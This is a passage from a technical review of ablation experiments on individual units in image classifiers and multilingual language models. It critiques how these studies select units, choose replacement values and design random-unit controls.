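| Activations used | AUC, all 25 attributes | AUC, "spotted" and "striped" |
|---|---|---|
| All layers (attribute-centric nodes) | 89.0% | 86.7% |
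| fc6 | 87.2% | 87.6% |
| fc7 | 87.7% | 86.9% |
| fc8 (the 1,000 class scores) | 86.9% | 85.9% |

The network's activations clearly carry information about attributes in new images. But Escorcia and colleagues do not mention using different classes for training and testing, so a "striped" detector fitted on tigers may have been tested on other tigers. The last row suggests that a detector could succeed without any node for stripes, because the fc8 layer contains only the network's scores for its 1,000 classes, and adding up the scores for "zebra", "tiger" and other striped classes would predict the attribute well.

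The attribute-centric nodes include some of these output nodes. After correcting for the size of each layer, fc8 had the largest share (22%), followed by fc7 (21%) and fc6 (18%), and no convolutional layer had more than 11%. These figures describe how densely the selected nodes fill each layer. The three fully connected layers contain about 1.4% of all nodes, so most of the selected nodes are in the convolutional layers.

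The small number of nodes per attribute is partly a result of the method. When several nodes carry nearly the same information, this kind of regression tends to keep one and set the coefficients of the others to zero, so a node it drops may represent the attribute as well as one it keeps.

### Removing the attribute-centric nodes

To test whether object recognition depends on these nodes, Escorcia and colleagues set the activations of the nodes for all 25 attributes to zero together. They then measured top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the true class is among the network's five highest scores. For comparison, they removed the same number of random nodes from each layer in ten runs. Removing the attribute-centric nodes reduced accuracy more than removing random nodes, and the difference sometimes exceeded 20 points.

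This comparison matches the nodes by layer but apparently not by activity. A node that is zero for every image cannot help predict an attribute, so the regression will not select it. A random set can include many such nodes, and removing them does no harm. The attribute-centric nodes might therefore matter more because they are more active, whether or not they are related to attributes. Random nodes with similar average activity and variability would have made a fairer comparison.

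The pooled set was also large, containing about 20% of all nodes and more than 80% of those in fc6 and fc7 at $\mu$ = 100. Beyond that point, the network could no longer tell classes apart. At $\mu$ = 10, the low end of the range, the regression barely predicted the attributes even on the photographs used to fit it.

Escorcia and colleagues do not say that they excluded the output nodes (fc8) from removal. Fixing the "zebra" score at zero would usually stop the network from answering "zebra", whatever its other layers represent. The random sets included just as many output nodes, so this is unlikely to explain the average gap, but it could explain some of the results for particular classes. Removing the nodes for "black", "brown" and "furry" did the most harm to classes such as the indri (a lemur), the Chesapeake Bay retriever and the gazelle, and none to bathtubs and chains. If the regression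 had selected the "indri" output because indris are furry, removing it would directly impair recognition of indris. Repeating the experiment with fc8 intact would show how much of the pattern comes from earlier layers.

### Co-adapted units

The effect of removing a unit also depends on the units that work with it. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, found signs of such dependence by transplanting layers from one network to another:

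1. Split the 1,000 ImageNet classes at random into two halves, A and B, and train an eight-layer network on each.
2. Copy the first $n$ layers of the A network and freeze them.
3. Add new layers with random weights on top, train these on B, and measure accuracy on new images of B's classes.

As a control, Yosinski and colleagues did the same with layers copied from the B network, which were already suited to B's classes. The original B network was 62.5% accurate. The control matched it with one or two copied layers but did worse with three to six, and worst with four or five. Its frozen layers were identical to the original's, so the loss must come from how the new layers learned to use them. They conclude that neighbouring layers had co-adapted during training, so that their features depended on each other in ways the upper layers could not relearn alone.

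Without the control, all of the loss in the transfer results would have looked like a lack of general features. With three to five layers copied from the A network, most of the loss came from broken co-adaptation. With six or seven, most came from features too specific to A's classes. By the last copied layer, accuracy was 8 points below the original network's. When one half contained only man-made things and the other only natural ones, the gap grew to 25 points.

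This experiment tests new classes, but it is not zero-shot learning, because the upper layers train on hundreds of labelled images of each one. It also measures the dependence of whole layers on one another. For single units, a made-up case shows how the same dependence can mislead an ablation study. Suppose unit 1 responds to any strong pattern and unit 2 only to spots, and a unit in the next layer subtracts the second from the first:

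| Image | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Next layer | Next layer without unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Leopard | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Horse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A unit in the next layer detects stripes. Removing unit 2 makes that unit respond to leopards as well, even though unit 2 never responded to stripes. This shows that the network depends on unit 2 to recognise stripes, but not that unit 2 represents them.

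### Selectivity and importance

If selective units did most of the work in a network, removing them should do the most damage. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) tested this in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*. They used a fully connected network trained on handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one trained on ImageNet. For each unit they computed

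$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\bar a_{\max} - \bar a_{\text{rest}}}{\bar a_{\max} + \bar a_{\text{rest}}}$$

where $\bar a_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and $\bar a_{\text{rest}}$ is its average for all the other classes. The index is 1 if only one class activates the unit and 0 if all classes activate it equally.

They then removed each unit in turn and measured how much the network's error on test images grew. On digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095, and many highly selective units made almost no difference. On CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. Early layers produced most of this negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. In the ImageNet network, selective units did not appear to matter more either.

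DeepMind (2018), where the researchers worked, took the results to mean that individual neurons may be much less important than they first appear. For attribute units, this goes further than the evidence, because the index measures selectivity for a class. In a ten-class network with four striped classes, a stripe unit might have an activation of 3 for each striped class and 0 for the other six. Then $\bar a_{\text{rest}}$ is 9 ÷ 9 = 1, and the unit's selectivity is (3 − 1) ÷ (3 + 1) = 0.5. A unit with an activation of 3 for zebras and 1 for every other class gets the same score, so the index does not distinguish a perfect attribute detector from a mediocre class detector. Morcos and colleagues found similar results with mutual information, which captures information about several classes, but they point out that they did not measure selectivity for features.

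The study also examined generalisation to new images of familiar classes. As units were removed, networks that had to memorise shuffled labels lost accuracy faster than networks trained on the true labels. Among 200 CIFAR-10 networks trained on true labels, the five that generalised best were also more robust to the removal of units than the five that generalised worst. A network that depends heavily on a few units is therefore more likely to have memorised its training images. Whether this also holds for generalisation to new classes is an open question, because every test image came from a class in the training data.

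### How an average hides damage to one class

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied to Morcos and colleagues in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. They removed units from versions of AlexNet and ResNet-18 trained on either ImageNet or Places, a dataset with 365 kinds of scene, and measured the change in accuracy for each class. In the AlexNet trained on Places, one unit in the last convolutional layer responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms.

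Both results can be true because every class has the same number of test images, so the overall drop is the average of the class drops:

$$\Delta_{\text{overall}} = \frac{1}{365}\sum_{c=1}^{365}\Delta_c$$

Accuracy on youth hostels and bedrooms falls by a combined 38 points, but averaged over all 365 classes this is only 0.10 points, about half of the total drop. Gains in other classes can offset even larger losses. If removing a unit lowered accuracy on one class by 50 points and raised it on each of the other 364 by about 0.14 points, overall accuracy would not change. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls did lower accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points, and when Zhou and colleagues removed a unit, accuracy on some classes usually rose slightly.

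Removing a single unit from the last convolutional layer never lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point, but for more than half the units, it lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that selective units were not more important to overall accuracy, although removing a more selective unit tended to cause a larger drop in the class it affected most. They also fitted a classifier on three networks to predict which class would lose the most accuracy when a unit was removed, based on how well the unit matched a list of labelled concepts. In two other networks, the classifier picked the right class out of 365 for 39% of the units.

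Removing almost any unit changes some close decisions, so the largest drop in accuracy among hundreds of classes needs to be compared with what chance would produce. If removing an irrelevant unit changes whether the answer is right for 4% of images, with gains and losses equally likely, the net change in a class with 200 test images, as in Places, has a standard deviation of about 1.4 percentage points. The largest drop among 365 such classes will typically be about 4 points. ImageNet has 1,000 classes with 50 test images each, so the largest drop there would be about 9 points. Losses of 23 or 50 points are far too large to be due to chance, but a 10-point loss in one ImageNet class may be.

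Zhou and colleagues compared removing units with a baseline in which they rotated the same layer's activations and removed the resulting random directions. The largest drops in class accuracy were smaller for these directions than for the original units. This is better evidence that units have a special role than the accuracy of a zero-shot classifier, because a rotation can leave that accuracy unchanged.

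They also removed units one at a time, each time choosing the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Accuracy on that class fell by an average of 28 points after five removals and by more than 40 after ten. Removing random units made a negligible difference, but those units weren't selected for their effect on the class, so a greedy search through rotated directions would be a fairer comparison.

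More recent work reports similar patterns. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) found that removing a ResNet-50 unit that responds to cats' eyes mainly lowers accuracy on feline classes. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) found that removing class-specific units from an audio model did more targeted harm than removing random units.

However, if removing a unit lowers accuracy on a few related classes, that does not identify the property the unit detects. Accuracy would fall on all the feline classes whether the unit detected whiskers or fur. Similarly, bedrooms and youth hostels have more in common than beds, so a unit that affects both classes may detect something else.

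### Selective units early in training

The importance of selective units also changes during training. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) followed ResNet-50 networks through 90 epochs (passes over ImageNet). Selectivity rose sharply in the first epoch. It then fell within a few epochs in the early and middle parts of the network but stayed high in the last part.

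They removed units at different stages of training, starting with the most selective or choosing at random. In the early and middle parts of a fully trained network, removing the most selective units first did less harm than removing random ones, as Morcos and colleagues had found. In the last part, it did more harm. Selective units in the earlier parts mattered more at the start of training than later, but even then they mattered less than random ones.

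Ranadive and colleagues then added a penalty on selectivity in the early and middle layers. A strong penalty from the start of training clearly lowered the network's final accuracy. When they introduced the same penalty after one epoch or later, the network did almost as well as one trained without it. They conclude that selective units help the network start learning and that those left at the end are remnants of this phase.

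The first half of this conclusion is less secure than the second, because a strong penalty applied to random weights could disrupt learning in ways other than preventing selective units from forming. The late-penalty result is easier to interpret. It shows that a network can reach nearly full accuracy with much less selectivity in its earlier layers, so a researcher who finds a selective unit there can't assume that the network needs it, or even needs any unit of that kind.

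### Redundancy and compensation

Redundancy can hide a unit's role when units are removed one at a time. Suppose a network labels an image "zebra" only if its stripe signal is at least 1, and two units each contribute 1.5 to that signal. Removing either unit leaves a signal of 1.5, so accuracy does not change and the unit appears useless, but removing both leaves 0, and the network misses every zebra.

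In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained a network with only 30 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits, then removed units from its first hidden layer singly and in pairs. Removing a pair could do more damage than the two separate removals combined. For one pair, more than half of the sixes were misclassified only when both units were missing.

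Some training methods encourage redundancy. Dropout, for example, switches off random units during training, which can lead a network to copy information to several units. Morcos and colleagues found that networks trained with dropout tolerated the loss of units up to the fraction dropped in training. Beyond that fraction, the performance of networks that had memorised shuffled labels fell quickly.

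Zhou and colleagues applied dropout to the last convolutional layer of their scene network. The largest drop in accuracy on any one class from removing a single unit in that layer became much smaller, and fewer units matched a labelled concept. In the layer below, the largest drops grew, which Zhou and colleagues describe as compensation. Overall accuracy was only 2 points lower than without dropout, so two networks can recognise scenes about equally well while depending on single units to very different degrees.

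A damaged network can also compensate through retraining. Meyes and colleagues removed 25% of the channels in one layer of the 19-layer network VGG-19, then retrained it. After one epoch, top-5 accuracy was less than a point below its original level. Even after repeated rounds had removed about 80% of the layer's channels, retraining could restore accuracy to within 4 points of the original. Other channels could evidently do the work of the removed ones. But accuracy after retraining doesn't show whether the undamaged network used the removed channels, so accuracy before retraining is the relevant measure of that.

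Retraining cannot always repair a network after particular weights are removed. In *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) removed individual weights, which they call neurons. Removing the largest 10% lowered accuracy by 10% to 20%, and retraining did not restore it. Nearly all of the lasting damage came from about the largest 0.1%. Even so, a weight's size was a poor guide to its importance. At most about 25% of the top tenth by size were also in the top tenth by effect on accuracy, compared with the 10% expected if the two rankings were unrelated.

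Later layers can also compensate for a missing signal without any retraining. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) measured this in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*. When they fixed the activations of all the units in one layer of CLIP's image network at their averages, accuracy on ImageNet fell to 52.3%. In a second test, they averaged only the signals that pass from these units through later attention layers directly to the output. Accuracy was lower, at 29.6%, even though this blocks fewer of the units' routes to the output.

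Gandelsman and colleagues attribute the difference to self-repair, in which later layers adjust when the whole signal is missing. Part of the difference may also arise because blocking one route and leaving the others open creates a combination of signals that the network never produces by itself. Whatever the cause, the two figures show that the apparent importance of a group of units depends heavily on how researchers remove it.

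### Unnatural activations

The value that replaces a unit's activation matters too. Suppose a unit's activation is 4 for plain animals and 6 for striped ones, and a unit in the next layer subtracts 4 and applies a ReLU:

| First unit | Next unit, plain animal | Next unit, striped animal |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0 | 2 |
| Fixed at its average, 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Fixed at zero | 0 | 0 |

Replacing the first unit's output with zero or with its average erases the difference between plain and striped animals. With zero, the next unit always receives the input it would get for a plain animal, so the network might misclassify all its zebras and none of its horses. The average lies between the values for plain and striped animals, so errors could appear in either class. The pattern of accuracy loss across classes, which Zhou and colleagues use to identify a unit's role, can therefore depend on the replacement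 value.

Morcos and colleagues found that fixing units at their average activations did more harm in CIFAR-10 networks than fixing them at zero. This is probably because a ReLU unit is often zero anyway. If its activation is 0 for 95% of images and 10 for the rest, its average is 0.5, a value it never takes.

Setting a unit's activation to zero is more doubtful in language models. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) instead replaces the activation with its value on an alternative input, so that the new value is one the network produces. For an image classifier, the alternative could be the same photograph with the animal's stripes painted over. This would also make the test more specific, because only the part of the unit's response that depends on the stripes would change.

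### Accuracy on unseen classes

None of these experiments shows that a unit helps a network recognise unseen classes. Escorcia, Morcos, Zhou, Meyes, Ranadive and their respective colleagues measured accuracy on classes from the network's training data. Yosinski and colleagues tested new classes, but only after training the upper layers on labelled images of them.

Studies of CLIP come closer, because its standard test does not involve a classifier trained on labelled images. In *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025), by Kwon, Lee and Choi, removing sets of connected units affected CLIP and two ordinary classifiers as follows:

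| Network | Accuracy, intact | Random units removed | Selected units removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 76.6% | 77.2% | 58.5% |
| Swin | 81.9% | 81.3% | 36.9% |
| CLIP | 62.2% | 59.8% | 23.8% |

Kwon and colleagues start each set with units whose activation for a particular image is in the top 1% across the dataset. They then add the units in later layers whose activations fall most when the earlier ones are silenced. The selected units are therefore unusually active and influential, and the random units used for comparison match them only in number. As with the attribute-centric nodes, removing the selected units should do more damage than removing random ones, even if no set represents a concept. The test classes also come from ImageNet, so they are unlikely to be new to CLIP.

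*Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) reports that suppressing some of CLIP's attention heads, the components that combine information from different parts of an image, raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1 to 1.5 points. But the method chose the heads with the help of 500 ImageNet training images paired with phrases in the style of the test, so the gain relies on labelled examples from the benchmark.

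Other interventions test familiar classes under new conditions. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) used Waterbirds, a dataset in which some birds appear against unusual backgrounds. Removing selected sparse-autoencoder features from one layer raised accuracy on the worst-affected group from 22.4% to 36.6%, while removing random features from that layer left it at 22.4%. That layer was the best of 12, and several others showed little or no gain. *Certified Circuits* (2026) instead keeps only a selected set of units, and finds that sets that are stable when the sample of images changes also work better on shifted data.

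No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have removed individual units and then measured accuracy on classes known to be absent from training. The experiment would not be difficult. ALE scores an image $x$ for class $c$ as $h(x)^{\top} W a_c$, which is a sum over the units in the layer it reads. Removing unit $i$ from that layer therefore changes the score by exactly

$$\Delta F(x, c) = -h_i(x)\,(W a_c)_i$$

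If a unit's activation for a zebra photograph is 2.0, and its weights are 0.3 for "zebra" and −0.1 for "horse", setting the activation to zero lowers the zebra score by 0.6 and raises the horse score by 0.2. A researcher could calculate this for every unit and test image without running the network again. No later layers would compensate for the removal or receive unnatural activations, but the result would still depend on whether the activation is replaced with zero or with its average.

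The dataset would need many unseen classes, because in a set of ten animals only a few are likely to be striped. CUB has 50 unseen kinds of bird and labels the attributes of each image, so it could be used to compare how much removing units harms the classification of birds with and without a given marking.

It would also help to run the test twice, once with $W$ unchanged and once after refitting it on the seen classes without the unit. The first run shows whether the existing classifier uses the unit, and the second shows whether other units can replace it. If accuracy on striped unseen birds fell in the first run and recovered in the second, the classifier would have been using a stripe unit that other units could replace.

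## Changing units in multilingual language models

Researchers have changed units in multilingual language models and then measured zero-shot cross-lingual transfer. This work is closer to the missing experiment than the work on image classifiers. To measure the transfer, they fine-tune a model on a task in one language, usually English, and test it on the same task in another. For example, the model trains on pairs of English sentences labelled "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral", according to whether the first sentence implies the second, rules it out or does neither. It then has to label pairs of Hindi sentences.

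The model's original training data included Hindi text, but its training data for this task did not. The three possible answers stay the same, so this tests transfer to a new domain rather than to unseen classes, and the model needs no side information. The closest parallel among the image studies is a model trained on photographs of lions and sketches of other things, then asked to recognise a sketch of a lion.

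Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, asked whether changing the units associated with a language could improve this kind of transfer. They used Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) and Mistral Nemo (12 billion). The tasks were XNLI (the sentence-pair task above) and XQuAD, in which the model has to search a passage for the answer to a question. They fine-tuned on English data and tested XNLI in Vietnamese, Hindi and Urdu, and XQuAD in Vietnamese, Hindi and Chinese. They picked these languages because scores in them were relatively low.

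### Finding language-specific units

The main selection method, language activation probability entropy (LAPE), looks for units that are active in only a few languages. For each unit, let $r_l$ be the fraction of the time that its activation is positive on text in language $l$. Dividing by the total over all languages gives shares that add up to 1, and the score is the entropy of these shares:

$$P_l = \frac{r_l}{\sum_{l'} r_{l'}}, \qquad \text{LAPE} = -\sum_l P_l \ln P_l$$

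A low score means that most of the unit's activity comes from a few languages. Here are three made-up units:

| Unit | Active on English | Active on Vietnamese | Active on Hindi | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 2% | 36% | 0.39 |
| B | 2% | 18% | 20% | 0.86 |
| C | 30% | 30% | 30% | 1.10 |

Unit A counts as a Hindi unit, and unit C has the highest possible entropy for three languages. The score depends on which languages are in the comparison. Without Vietnamese, unit B would have an entropy of 0.30 and would look like a Hindi unit too.

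To avoid this dependence, Mondal and colleagues also ranked units by how often their activation exceeds a high threshold, the 90th percentile. Their formula takes the percentile from each unit's own activations in the language, but every unit would exceed that threshold 10% of the time, so it could not be used to rank them. They presumably took the percentile from a larger group of units. This method does not compare languages, so it could select units that are very active in all of them. The two methods chose mostly different units, so neither set can include nearly all of a language's units unless most of the other set is wrong.

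### Overwriting and fine-tuning the units

At test time, Mondal and colleagues replaced the activation of each selected unit with a constant. They tried zero and several statistics of the unit's activations on Wikipedia text in the target language, including the mean, the 90th percentile and the 10th percentile. The table shows accuracy on XNLI when the units were selected by entropy.

| Model and language | No change | Mean | 90th percentile | Zero | 10th percentile |
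|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, Vietnamese | 80.5% | 79.5% | 79.0% | 79.8% | 77.7% |
| Llama 3.1, Hindi | 75.0% | 75.2% | 74.9% | 74.4% | 75.1% |
| Llama 3.1, Urdu | 70.0% | 70.4% | 69.3% | 68.5% | 68.7% |
| Mistral Nemo, Vietnamese | 80.5% | 80.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% | 80.5% |
| Mistral Nemo, Hindi | 76.1% | 69.8% | 66.9% | 74.9% | 72.4% |
| Mistral Nemo, Urdu | 66.8% | 66.5% | 67.0% | 66.9% | 65.4% |

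Across both models, both selection methods and eight replacement values, they made 96 such comparisons on XNLI. The largest gain was 0.6 points.

The effects on XQuAD were larger and mostly harmful. Setting the entropy-chosen Chinese units in Llama 3.1 to their 90th percentiles reduced exact matches from 56% to 3%. A more lenient score based on overlapping words fell only from 77.5 to 56.1, so many answers must still have contained some of the right words. Setting the units chosen by the other method to their means raised exact matches in Chinese from 56% to 61%, but the same change in Mistral Nemo lowered them from 47% to 46%.

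Mondal and colleagues suggest that the units also carry information needed for the task, as superposition would predict, and that overwriting them with a constant erases it. They did not overwrite random units for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the damage is specific to the units they chose.

They did use random units as a control for fine-tuning. They trained the weights of the English units, the target-language units or both on the English XNLI data, along with the attention layers. Llama 3.1 scored 74.9% on Hindi in all three cases. Training ten random units per layer gave 74.8%, and training only the attention layers had given 75.0%. Training the units therefore made no difference, whichever ones were chosen.

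This is a weak test of whether Hindi units can help, because the entropy score favours units that are rarely active in other languages. English sentences may hardly activate the Hindi units, so training on English may barely change those units' weights.

### What counts as switching a unit off

Earlier studies switched off language-specific units by setting them to zero, but Mondal and colleagues argue that zero is a poor "off" value. On Hindi text, the activations they recorded in Llama 3.1 had a mean of −0.27 and a 75th percentile of −0.06, so at least three quarters of them were below zero. Setting units to zero also made the models worse at predicting text, without a matching loss of accuracy on the tasks.

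The XQuAD results only partly support this argument. In Llama 3.1, setting entropy-chosen Vietnamese units to the 10th percentile lowered exact matches from 41% to 10%, while setting them to zero lowered exact matches only to 32%. For Hindi units, however, zero did more harm, lowering exact matches from 38% to 23%, while the 10th percentile lowered them only to 37%.

The recorded values also don't fit Mondal and colleagues' definition of a unit's activation, which is the output of the activation function. Llama's function, $\text{SiLU}(x) = x/(1+e^{-x})$, never gives an output below about −0.28, yet the 10th percentile for Hindi is −0.68, so the recorded values must be inputs. If they inserted −0.68 after the function, the rest of the network received a value it could never receive in normal use, and the resulting damage would be weak evidence of what the unit normally does.

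Here, "off" can mean either that a unit's activation is zero or that it is at the value it has when the language is absent, which need not be zero. Each unit's activation scales a fixed vector that the layer adds to the model's running total, so a unit at zero adds nothing.

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) shows how much the value assigned to a unit can matter. It selects units by comparing histograms of their activations in seven languages, using the overlap measure Ozeki and Okatani used for attributes. In Llama 3.1, it finds 188 English units with an average activation of 0.05 on English text and 0.69 on other languages. Setting these units to zero hardly changes their activity on English text, and it raised the model's loss on English (the average negative log-probability of the correct next token) by only 0.011. Setting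 each unit to its average on the other languages raised the loss by 1.466, so the typical probability of the correct token fell by a factor of about 4.3.

The position of zero does not explain every case. Spanish units had an average activation of −0.01 on other languages, almost zero, yet the two replacements raised the loss by 0.17 and 1.84. The activations of individual units may be well above or below that average.

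The study also includes a stronger control than most of the experiments on image classifiers do. Random units in the same layers were moved by the same number of standard deviations as the selected ones. Averaged over the seven languages, moving the random units raised the loss by 0.013, while moving the selected units raised it by 1.198. The size of the change alone therefore cannot explain the larger increase.

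### The transfer neurons hypothesis

Tezuka and Inoue (2025), in *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, looked for units that move information between languages. They start from evidence that the early layers of a multilingual model represent each language in its own region of activation space. In the middle layers, sentences with the same meaning move closer together in a shared region near the one for English, and in the last layers the languages separate again. They hypothesize that particular units produce these movements. Type-1 units, in layers 1 to 20, push activations towards the shared region. Type-2 units, in layers 21 to 32, push them towards the region of the output language.

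To find Type-1 units, Tezuka and Inoue averaged the activations for English sentences and their translations to get the centre $C$ of the shared region in each layer. They then scored each unit by how much its contribution brings a sentence closer to this centre:

$$\text{score}_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left[\cos(h_k + \alpha_{i,k} v_i,\ C) - \cos(h_k,\ C)\right]$$

Here $h_k$ is the running total for sentence $k$ before the layer's units act on it, $\alpha_{i,k}$ is the unit's activation, and $v_i$ is the vector that the activation scales. Suppose $h_k$ is (1, 0) and $C$ is (1, 1), so their cosine is 0.71. A unit that adds (0, 0.5) raises the cosine to 0.95, so it scores 0.24. A unit that adds a smaller vector in the same direction, (0, 0.05), scores only 0.03.

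For each of four languages, Tezuka and Inoue zeroed the 1,000 highest-scoring units, about 0.2% of the units in the model. They measured alignment as how much more similar English sentences were to their translations than to unrelated sentences. On sentences they had not used to select the units, alignment fell sharply, while zeroing 1,000 random units from the same layers had almost no effect. The pattern held in LLaMA3-8B, Mistral-7B and Aya Expanse 8B.

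### How much of the result the selection explains

Part of this result is expected from how the units were selected. Removing the units that pull activations most strongly towards the centre of the shared region should leave activations further from it. The loss of alignment does not follow automatically from the scores, because every sentence has the same centre, and a unit could pull all sentences towards it without bringing a sentence closer to its own translation than to an unrelated sentence.

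But as the example shows, the selection also favours units with large contributions, and removing these should disturb the network more than removing random units. A fairer control would remove units that add equally large vectors in directions that do not lead towards the shared region.

When the Japanese units in LLaMA3-8B were turned off, the average activation for Japanese sentences at layer 20 kept almost none of its original direction (its cosine with the original was −0.02). For Italian, the cosine was −0.15. The loss of alignment in this model may therefore be one symptom of a general breakdown. Mistral and Aya give better evidence, because the corresponding cosines were between 0.83 and 0.95.

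The units are also not specific to one language. Switching off the Dutch Type-1 units in LLaMA3-8B disturbed Japanese sentences almost as much as switching off the Japanese ones. Of all the units in the Dutch and Italian sets combined, 75% were in both.

### Effects on answering questions

Tezuka and Inoue then tested the models on MKQA, a set of factual questions in many languages. They call this test zero-shot because the prompt contains no worked examples, but they did not fine-tune the models on an English version of the task. The table shows how much word-overlap scores fell on questions where the intact model had scored above 0.5. Average scores before the change were between 0.64 and 0.73.

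| Language | LLaMA3-8B | Mistral-7B | Aya Expanse 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Korean | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Dutch | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Italian | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.28 |

Changing random units lowered the scores by at most 0.04, so the selected units clearly matter. But in all three models, scores fell further for Dutch and Italian than for Japanese and Korean, even though Dutch and Italian kept more of their alignment with English. If the models failed because sentences no longer reached the shared region, scores should have fallen most for the worst-aligned languages. The questions that passed the 0.5 threshold may differ between languages, which could explain some of this mismatch.

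On MMLU-ProX, a multilingual exam, LLaMA3-8B's score fell to zero in Japanese (from 20%), Korean (from 21%) and French (from 27%). Guessing should get some questions right, so zero in all 14 subjects suggests that the model no longer gave usable answers. In a separate writing test, it produced gibberish. Mistral's score in Japanese fell from 17.5% to 7.2%, and Aya's from 26.5% to 16.9%.

Tezuka and Inoue conclude that Type-1 units are essential for reasoning, but they do not report English scores with those units turned off. If English scores fell as far as Italian scores, the units would be needed for answering questions in general, not for transfer between languages.

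The Type-2 results are easier to connect with language. With these units turned off, models sometimes gave a sensible answer in the wrong language, such as an English email for a Japanese request. This suggests that some of what these units do is separate from working out the answer, although LLaMA3-8B again produced gibberish for many prompts.

Better alignment also does not guarantee that a model uses two languages' features in the same way. Bogdanov and Huang (2026), in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, trained sparse autoencoders to produce similar features for the same maths problem in six languages. They then swapped the values of shared features between languages and measured how much the model's output changed. In all 16 layers tested in Google's Gemma, the training increased the similarity between languages but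 made the swaps more disruptive.

Other evidence does support shared mechanisms, though not necessarily in single units. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports groups of directions that control sentence structure. Interventions on these directions transferred between languages more than controls did.

### Why necessary units may not improve transfer

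The two 2025 studies mostly answer different questions, although they seem to disagree about whether units matter for transfer. Tezuka and Inoue removed units to test whether they are necessary, while Mondal and colleagues mainly tested whether changing units is sufficient to improve transfer. A unit can be necessary for transfer even if changing it does not improve transfer.

Suppose a model maps 90% of Hindi questions correctly into the shared region, answers half of those correctly and gets every other question wrong. Its accuracy is 45%. Switching off the units that do the mapping would lower accuracy to zero, but making them map every question correctly would raise it only to 50%, because the model would still lack the information to answer the other half.

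*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) draws a similar distinction for facts. The study trained English models further on Persian text and changed the training data to block ways of learning the facts other than transfer. A strong representation of a subject in the English data was necessary but not sufficient for facts about it to transfer to Persian.

The studies also changed different units, since Type-1 units are mostly shared between languages and the entropy score is designed to exclude shared units. Setting a unit to its Hindi mean leaves its average activation on Hindi text unchanged, so it does not strengthen the unit there. It also removes any information carried by the unit's variation between sentences. Setting the unit to its 90th percentile raises the activation but removes the variation as well.

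In *CRANE*, Le and Li (2026) directly tested whether entropy-chosen units are necessary. They set "Vietnamese units" in LLaMA2-7B to zero and measured the model's accuracy on Belebele, a multiple-choice reading test on which guessing scores 25%. Accuracy rose from 37.2% to 38.3% when they removed entropy-chosen units, but fell to 36.0% when they removed the same number of random units. It fell to 22.3% when they removed units chosen by relevance, an estimate of how much each unit contributes to the model's output.

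They conclude that a unit can be active in a language without being necessary for it. However, changing units chosen for their contribution to the output is expected to cause some damage. The damage also extended beyond Vietnamese, as accuracy on an English exam fell from 45.8% to 35.2%.

The histogram method had more specific effects. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* reports that overwriting a language's units in Llama 3.1 lowered Belebele accuracy in that language by an average of 4.9 points and left it essentially unchanged in the others. On a set of maths problems, accuracy fell by an average of 9.4 points in the target language and 0.2 in the others. Some units therefore seem to be necessary for one language in particular, but whether researchers find them depends largely on how they select units and switch them off.

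### Attempts to improve transfer

Pokharel, Agrawal and Nagar (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Activation Steering for Multilingual Language Models*, argue that setting units to constants failed because it discards the input. Their method multiplies activations instead, so that they still vary from sentence to sentence. In six of the later layers, it multiplies units shared between languages by a number slightly below 1 and language-specific units by $1 + \alpha$. In an instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1, average XNLI accuracy rose from 42.4% to 45.0%, while overwriting units with their means gave 42.2%. The gain in Qwen 2.5 was only 0.2 points, and accuracy fell for some languages, such as Swahili in Llama, where it went from 41.1% to 38.4%.

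On XQuAD and a story-completion task, the largest improvements came from switching off the language-specific units ($\alpha = -1$, which multiplies them by zero) rather than strengthening them. Activations also generally became less similar to those for English, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that closer alignment improves transfer.

Some of the gain may have little to do with transfer. In two German examples from XQuAD, the intact model found the right answer but kept writing, while the modified model stopped after the answer. Removing the extra words raises the score even if the model understands German no better. Changing random units in the same layers would show whether the choice of units matters.

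Fine-tuning can work when the training text is in the target language. In *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Bäumel and colleagues (2025) trained only the weights of units chosen by entropy, using up to 100 million tokens of text in each of 12 languages, including Maltese and Welsh. This improved average performance on tasks in those languages more than training an equal number of random units or the whole model did. Llama 3.1's score for general abilities barely changed, from 63.1 to 63.0.

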